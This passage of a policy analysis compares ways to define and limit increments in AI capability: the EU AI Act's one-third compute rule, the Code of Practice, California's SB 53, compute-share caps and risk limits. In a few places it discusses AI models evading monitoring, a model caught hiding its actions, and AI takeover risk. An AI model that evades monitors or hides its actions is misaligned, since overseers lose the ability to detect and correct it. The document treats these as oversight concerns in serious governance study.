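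The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, to involve a lot of new data, and to create risks that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It accepts that few modifications may meet the test today and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says the threshold is also high so that most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

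R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics came from reinforcement learning that took only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Another company that did the same training on DeepSeek's base model would not have met the one-third test. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the test is only indicative, but the FAQ describes the compute threshold as the specific condition.

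A modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original model took. If it also cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines replace it with a legal threshold:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

Suppose a model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A modifier who knows this can use up to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, while one who does not know and cannot estimate it can use only a twentieth as much. Two companies could therefore do identical work and have different duties. The lower limit is cautious, but it penalises the modifier when the original developer keeps its training compute secret.

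*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, also notes that the guidelines leave much to case-by-case judgement. This matters less when a company becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk, because it has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

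The guidelines also settle some of the earlier questions about which operations to count. For models with systemic risk, developers should generally include all compute that contributes to capability. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps 10, it counts the compute for all 100. A merged model's count includes the compute used to train the models that went into it. But developers may leave out compute used for failed experiments or to train a distillation teacher or a reward model. For models without systemic risk, developers count only operations that directly contribute to changing the weights.

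Estimates may be wrong by up to 30%. If a company reports that its modification used 30% as much compute as the original model, the true share could be from 21% to 39%, even if the figure for the original is exact. Several companies could also modify a model in turn and each stay below the threshold. Suppose one company adds 30% to the original compute and a second adds the same amount. The second company's share is 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%, if it counts from the version it received. Neither company would become a provider, although together they added 60% of the original compute.

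### A developer's own updates

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that made the original model. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, and counts everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, as the same model. The consultation draft had allowed a provider's own modification to create a new model, but the final text does not (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

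The Commission takes this approach because developers distil, quantise and merge models in overlapping stages, which makes it hard to decide where one model ends and the next begins. R1 would count as the same model as V3, because both came from one pretraining run. OpenAI's o1 would probably count as the same model as GPT-4o, despite scoring 14 index points higher.

This causes less trouble under the AI Act than it would under a step limit. The Act's duties continue for the model's whole lifecycle, so the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it as it changes, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under a step limit that used the same definition, there would be no new generation to measure until the company began another large pretraining run, and the company could add as much reinforcement learning as it liked in the meantime.

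The definition of "the same model" also affects deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to those models throughout their lifecycle. A company that keeps improving an old base model therefore seems to get more time than one that trains a new one. The advantage is temporary, but it can influence what companies choose to train.

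The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions fail.

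### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to measuring an increment. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a report on each of its models with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable.

The company must update the report when it has good reason to think this explanation no longer holds. More post-training, new tools or a larger running-time budget can require an update if they materially change what the model can do, even though it is legally still the same model. The company must finish the new assessment before releasing such a change.

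The code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the company must not foresee materially different ways in which it could cause harm. In the notation used for hazard-specific limits, the first condition is roughly

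C_h(new) − C_h(reference) ≤ 0 for the hazard h

A company whose model exceeds the reference loses the lighter treatment but may still release the model after a full assessment. Because the reference must itself have been assessed, it is harder to pass off a large change as a series of small ones. The quick benchmarks are the weak point, because a stronger model could score no better than the reference if the tests fail to elicit its full capabilities.

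### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose judging whether a model is new partly by how differently it behaves. In their preferred method, an evaluator estimates several broad abilities of the original and the modified model, then adds up the differences:

d₁ = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + …

An alternative measure, d∞, uses only the largest single difference. Suppose one update adds 2 points to each of four abilities, while another adds 6 points to one ability and nothing to the rest.

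| Update | Sum of changes, d₁ | Largest change, d∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points in each of four abilities | 8 | 2 |
| 6 points in one ability | 6 | 6 |

They favour the sum because it reflects all the abilities and because successive changes in the same direction add up. Two updates that each raise an ability by 2 points put the model at a distance of 4 from the original. For a step limit, the largest change in any one ability seems more useful, since a jump in one dangerous ability can matter more than small gains in several. Both measures count losses as well as gains. A model that became 6 points worse at mathematics would be as new as one that became 6 points better, which is reasonable for a documentation rule but not for a limit on progress.

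An evaluator could instead compare the two models' answers question by question. This would show the difference between two models that each score 70% but get different questions right. It is better at detecting narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chooses. Neither method covers better prompts or tools, because these leave the model itself unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the threshold for either method as a policy choice and do not set one.

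### California and New York

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, used a fixed amount of compute. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a distinct covered model, while fine-tuning it with less would have produced a "covered model derivative". The bill generally covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the cut-off was 30% of the training compute of the smallest such model, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought that focusing on the largest models could overlook smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous.

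Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model whose original training took 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore become a frontier model after three rounds of fine-tuning of 10^25 each, which would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^26.

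SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a report. Developers can therefore update the test as training methods change, and outsiders can at least criticise a bad definition. Under a step limit, though, a company would have a strong reason to choose a definition that exempted its most valuable updates.

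The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and its compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, which has no distillation clause.

Because of its $5 million threshold, the clause would have applied mainly to companies that used a frontier model to train another large model, and would have missed many that trained small ones. If renting an H100 costs $3 an hour and the chip runs at 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model needed about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass through its training examples, less than a ten-thousandth as much.

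Ansari summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways around compute thresholds: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and giving a model more running time. Counting the compute of earlier models, as the EU and California do in some cases, helps with the first three but not the fourth, because extra running time adds no training compute.

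### Medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration requires the maker of a cleared medical device to apply again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to its intended use. The agency's guidance tells makers to compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version, so they cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. Since 2022, US law has also let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they might have. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. This approach is promising for routine AI updates, but it works best for a device with a narrow task, such as a tumour detector, whose maker can promise to keep its accuracy above a certain level. It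 is much harder to list everything that a general-purpose model might learn from more reinforcement learning.

The US aviation regulator requires a new type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, when a change is so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete investigation of whether the design complies with the rules. For smaller changes, the manufacturer can amend the existing certificate, and unaffected parts can often keep to older standards. This avoids repeating years of tests, but it can hide interactions between old and new parts. Boeing certified the 737 MAX through an amendment to a certificate first issued in 1967. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international panel of regulators recommended in 2019 that authorities evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft. The equivalent for an AI model would be to test the model, its tools and its safeguards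 together, even if the company changed only one of them.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a fully assessed model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scores 160 on a capability index. Three modifications follow:

- **The efficient fine-tune** uses 10^25 FLOP, or 5% of the original compute, and raises the score to 170.
- **The wasteful fine-tune** uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40%, and leaves the score at 160.
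- **The distilled model** starts as a small model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 135. Training on the large model's outputs takes 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the small model's compute, and raises its score to 155.

The table shows how each test would probably classify them. For comparison, the last row applies a step limit of 5 index points.

| Test | Efficient fine-tune (+10) | Wasteful fine-tune (0) | Distilled model (+20) |
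|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | Depends on the system's purpose and planned changes | Same | Same |
| EU one-third rule, for another company's model | Not a new provider | New provider | Not a new provider |
| EU lifecycle rule, for the developer's own model | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| EU Code of Practice | Same model, new full assessment | Same model, possibly no new assessment | Probably outside the safety chapter |
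| California's SB 53 | Report if "substantially modified" | Report if "substantially modified" | Not a frontier model |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Derivative | New covered model | Not a covered model |
| 5-point step limit | Over the limit | Within the limit | Depends on the baseline |

For a step limit, the one-third rule and SB 1047 give the wrong result for both fine-tunes. They miss the one whose gain is worth more than eight months of recent progress and catch the wasteful one, which did not improve the model. The EU's result for the wasteful fine-tune is defensible for other purposes. A modification of that size probably used a lot of new data, which the public and copyright holders may want to know about, and it might have changed the model's behaviour in ways that an index does not measure. But neither is a reason to treat the model as a large step in capability.

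The lifecycle rule would not treat any of the three increments as a new model if the original developer makes the changes, because it classifies models by their pretraining run. The developer's continuing duties would still apply to the efficient fine-tune, and the Code of Practice helps with these. Of the existing AI tests, the code gives the most sensible results for the two fine-tunes, because it requires a new assessment when capability changes materially, however little compute the company used. It sets no maximum capability gain, so a developer could release the stronger model after justifying the risks.

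Under SB 53, whether a developer must report either fine-tune depends on its own definition of a substantial modification. A company that defined it by added compute would report the wasteful fine-tune, while one that defined it by capability would report the efficient one. A company whose definition required a new pretraining run would report neither.

The distilled model falls outside most of the tests because it is small. Its total training compute is about 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presumed systemic risk and California's 10^26 for frontier models. The EU's count excludes the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher. Including that compute would put the distilled model above both thresholds, but this would be too strict for a weak model that learned little from its teacher. The Commission can also designate a low-compute model as having systemic risk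 based on its capabilities or impact, but it would first have to notice that the model had become almost as capable as its teacher.

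## Rules that combine compute and capability, and alternatives to both

Several rule designs use both compute and test results, each for the job it does better. Others instead restrict how companies divide their computing power or how much risk they may take.

### Compute as the trigger, capability as the test

In the oldest combination, growth in compute determines when a company must test a model, and the test results determine what it may do next. Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's framework from December 2023 called for tests at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's from May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, a company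 would reach six test points under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

Companies name the dangerous abilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. In one kind of test, novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. If a model has one of the named abilities, the company needs matching safeguards before going further.

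*RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence of responsible scaling policies, argues that they apply only when a model has abilities relevant to real harm, so their supporters can point to the harm they are meant to prevent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, adds that a conditional rule suits people with very different beliefs about AI progress. This is a political advantage because someone who expects no dangerous models should also expect the rule to impose little burden.

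According to the same defence, companies' choice of which dangerous ability to test hardly matters, because most dangerous abilities should rise together. Claude Mythos Preview casts doubt on this, because its cyber skills were about seven months ahead of the trend. The policies also depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play.

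The compute trigger has held up less well than the tests. OpenAI's o1 probably needed so little extra training compute that its raw compute would not have triggered a test under any of the three intervals. Effective compute can in principle include the gain from reasoning training, but a company has to test the model to measure that gain, which defeats the purpose of using compute to decide when to test.

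OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now tie their tests mainly to releases, and Anthropic relies on periodic risk reports. OpenAI's 2025 revision also uses more automated tests, which can keep up with frequent updates. Anthropic made its change in 2026, saying that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

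The US think tank IFP proposes a trigger based on automated AI research rather than an amount of compute. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or to making further automation safer.

### Capability as the gauge, compute as the control

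In the AI Futures Project's plan of August 2026, auditors would measure capability and the government would respond by changing how companies divide their compute. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research (work that makes models stronger). The AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5% of compute into capabilities research, so the effective share is about 10%.

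The plan requires publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that used its safety allocation to build stronger models would have to share the results with competitors who had spent nothing on them. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The plan therefore allows some exceptions and starts with a safety minimum of about 5% while auditors see how well it works.

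The government would measure progress with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally along with some private benchmarks, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. A measurement error would make the shares somewhat too strict or too loose for a while. This is less damaging than an error under a step limit, which could determine whether a company may use a model it has already built.

The adjustment would be slow, however. Suppose the target is 7 index points a year, half the recent rate. The expected gain over three months is 1.75 points, while the error in the measured difference between two models can easily be 3.5, so a regulator that changed the shares every quarter would mostly react to noise. After a year, the expected gain would be twice the error, but by then a company that had found a much better method could have been using it for a year.

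In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler control that caps the share of compute used for capabilities research. In its example, a company without a cap uses 66% of its compute for this research, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

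Unlike a limit on training runs, the cap also covers experiments, the generation of training data, and the compute that AI models use when they work as researchers. This last use matters more as AI does more of the research, because automated researchers use compute whenever they work. A company under a twofold limit on its largest training run could still use as many automated researchers as its chips allowed.

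Capping the share of compute that a company spends on research does not stop its research compute from growing, because its total compute can still grow. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute tripled every year, its research compute would return to the old level in about 16 months and keep tripling every year. This arithmetic is far cruder than Larsen and Dean's estimate, but it shows why a constant cap on the share tends to delay progress rather than permanently slow it. The AI Futures Project also says that most of the time gained comes at relatively low capability levels. It would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety. Lowering the cap as measured capability rises would shift some of the delay to that period.

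Somebody also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and admit there are many borderline cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting all of a company's work would be simple and hard to evade, but would leave no compute for safety research or customers. Their own definition has exemptions, and errs towards counting harmless work. It also treats activities that use little compute as negligible, which is its least convincing part, because Barnett's catalogue of pretraining innovations suggests that small experiments can lead to large gains. A company would still need compute to test such ideas at scale and to train with them, so the cap would slow the use of new ideas more than their discovery.

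To check compliance, a company would log every job its chips run, classify each one and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that this basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. For example, a company could use outside chips or mislabel its research. With further safeguards, they think the error could stay around 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

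Proposals also differ on who should give up compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would do nearly the reverse, sending most of the compute to customers. But Gan's model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so it does not test the long slowdowns that the AI Futures Project favours. It also assumes that more compute reliably improves safety.

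### Several measures at once

Any single limit encourages companies to improve whatever it does not count. Lorica argues against a single speed limit, and says that how much of model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

The objection is strongest against a narrow measure such as pretraining loss. It is weaker against a cap on all capabilities research, because pretraining and reinforcement learning both count toward that cap.

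Kaplan's reply to Pachocki offers a broader set of measures. His stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he would track three things alongside loss:

- the model's overall capability after all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much it speeds up AI research

The first covers gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't measure. The second can reveal a large step that would barely change a general index. Suppose a new model scores only 3 index points above the old one, but the company's monitors now miss 20% of its attempts to do something forbidden, up from 5%. The model would meet a 5-point limit on general capability, though the number of undetected attempts could be four times as high. The company could also comply with a limit on evasion in a useful way, by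 improving its monitors instead of weakening its model.

AI's effect on the speed of research is harder to measure. Suppose AI does a task ten times as fast as people, and the task used to take 30% of a project's time. The project now takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 times as long, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. AI could do nearly all of a company's coding without greatly speeding up its research if experiments and decisions took most of the time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates compute. The amount of research AI performs is relevant to speed but does not measure it.

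METR, an outside evaluator, used extensive access to Anthropic to try to estimate the acceleration directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A limit based on this measure would therefore rest on contested judgements, and the public could not check most of the evidence for them.

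Kaplan's list also leaves open how to combine the measures. If a company has to satisfy a separate limit on each one, a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another, but every additional limit adds false alarms. A weighted average would produce fewer false alarms, but it would let the company make up for a dangerous gain in evasion with slow progress elsewhere. Separate limits seem better suited to a safety rule, as long as the list stays short.

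Kaplan thinks these measures could support Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. This speed limit is one of Amodei's five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and pacing the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the pacing principle in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved correspondingly.

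This resembles Pachocki's common limits more than a step limit, because progress past each threshold would depend on safety work. A "corresponding" improvement is hard to define, since nobody knows how much better a company's monitoring should be before its model gains another 5 points. Lifland prefers caps on research compute, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

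Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's approach to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop. Step limits likewise help only if warning signs appear before the danger does, and people disagree about whether current tests would provide them.

### Limits on assessed risk

A regulator could limit risk directly instead of setting a fixed increment. The company would make a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that it can build and use the model safely enough. A step could then be as large as the evidence supported. The regulator might let a narrow model under tight security gain 15 points, but might make a company stop using a model it had just caught hiding its actions.

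The AI Futures Project's version would require each company to keep its existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, below about 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same level of access as employees would each estimate the risk for the coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

The figure of 1% comes from an example in which a takeoff at full speed lasts 1.5 years and brings a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project supposes that regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total is

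1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

This is a very high risk for a regulator to accept. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the loss would be far greater. A monthly ceiling also permits more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts. If the slowdown stretched 18 months to 30, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of 1 − 0.99^90 ≈ 60%. For the slowdown to reduce total risk, a regulator would also have to lower the monthly ceiling or limit the risk over the whole period.

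A risk limit is attractive mainly because it rewards companies for being safer. Suppose a company could use a training method that is ten times less efficient but produces a model whose reasoning people can read. Under a compute limit, the company would get a weaker model for its allowance. A capability limit would allow the same step with either method, so the company would have no reason to choose the safer one. Under a risk limit, the company might be allowed a larger step if it used the safer method. It would also have reason to pay for better monitoring, to plan for a training run that produces too strong a model, and to give a named person the power to withdraw a misaligned model.

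All of this depends on who the assessors are. Suppose three of them put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. With equal weights, the average is about 1.2%, and the company fails. If the government replaces the most pessimistic assessor with one who says 0.5%, the average falls to 0.4%, and the company passes with the same model. Nobody could easily prove that the replacement was biased, because reasonable experts do disagree this much. A government could use the same discretion to punish a company it disliked.

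The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem. It points out that a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, and that a bribe to overlook forbidden training would be easier to expose than a biased risk estimate. It expects companies to press assessors for low risk estimates, and worries that a monthly limit would do little for safety research that takes years to produce results. In August it still called a risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, if the government had time to prepare. By December, the group had published a post arguing against pacing based on safety cases for now. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, although he thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment.

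Legal liability is another way to make companies care about risk without setting a fixed step between model generations. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but says that liability is not enough by itself because it does not fully align companies' incentives. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion faces the same maximum penalty for $1 trillion of damage as for $100 trillion, and if humanity went extinct, no one would be alive to bring a lawsuit.

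### What builds up under a limit

While a limit is in force, companies can accumulate chips, data and methods that they are not yet allowed to use fully. If the limit ends suddenly, they can use this *overhang* at once. Its makeup depends on what the rule restricts.

| What the rule limits | What can build up unused |
|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Chips, and methods that pay off only in larger runs |
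| Share of compute for capabilities research | Chips that serve customers but could switch to research |
| Pretraining loss | Chips, and better pretraining methods |
| Capability of the finished model | Chips, and better methods at every stage of training |
| Assessed risk | Anything the company cannot yet show to be safe |

The overhang of chips can grow quickly. If the largest training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, and a rule allows only twofold growth, the largest permitted run after three years is 8 times the original instead of 125 times. A company that had kept buying chips at the old rate could multiply its training compute by about 16 on the day the rule ended. It might buy fewer chips if it couldn't train with them, but it would still want many to serve its customers. If the 15% cap ended, going back to 66% would more than quadruple research compute without any new chips.

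A compute limit lets companies use most improved methods as soon as they find them, so those methods raise capability during the limit instead of adding to the overhang. A capability limit prevents this gain but leaves a larger stock of unused methods. It may also slow the growth of that stock if AI does much of the research, because the models doing the research would be weaker. A loss limit falls in between, but it adds the danger that companies spend the delay perfecting reinforcement learning on weak base models and then apply it to much stronger ones.

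Suppose capability would normally rise by 14 index points a year, and a rule halves this for two years. When the rule ends, the best model is 14 points below where it would have been. The lasting delay depends on how much of that gap companies can close immediately. The table assumes that progress then returns to its normal rate.

| Share of the gap closed at once | Jump on release | Lasting delay |
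|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 12 months |
| Half | 7 points | 6 months |
| All | 14 points | None |

In the last case, people still get extra time with the weaker models, which may help if they use it to improve monitoring or security. But they then face a jump nearly three times as large as a 5-point step limit would allow. If the rule's main purpose was to avoid large steps, they might have been better off without it.

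Restricting one stage of development while research continues may gain very little time. Lifland reports a modelling estimate that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, without stopping other research, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company can make up nearly all the lost time because its researchers keep finding better methods during the delay. This is a good reason to restrict research compute as well as training runs.

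A regulator can reduce the danger by ending a limit gradually. In the example, it could lift the yearly limit but keep a 5-point limit per generation, with three months between generations. Companies could then go up by at most 20 points a year, faster than the normal 14, and would need more than two years to close the gap. The regulator might ease a risk limit in a similar way as the evidence for safety improved.

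A limit can end gradually only if the regulator stays in control. A national limit might end abruptly because a rival country was catching up, and companies would then have the strongest reasons to use all the compute they had saved. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a purely American limit would probably not last long enough to build up a very large overhang. An international agreement could last for years and leave far more unused compute, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". The project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to make a sudden race less likely if such an agreement collapsed.
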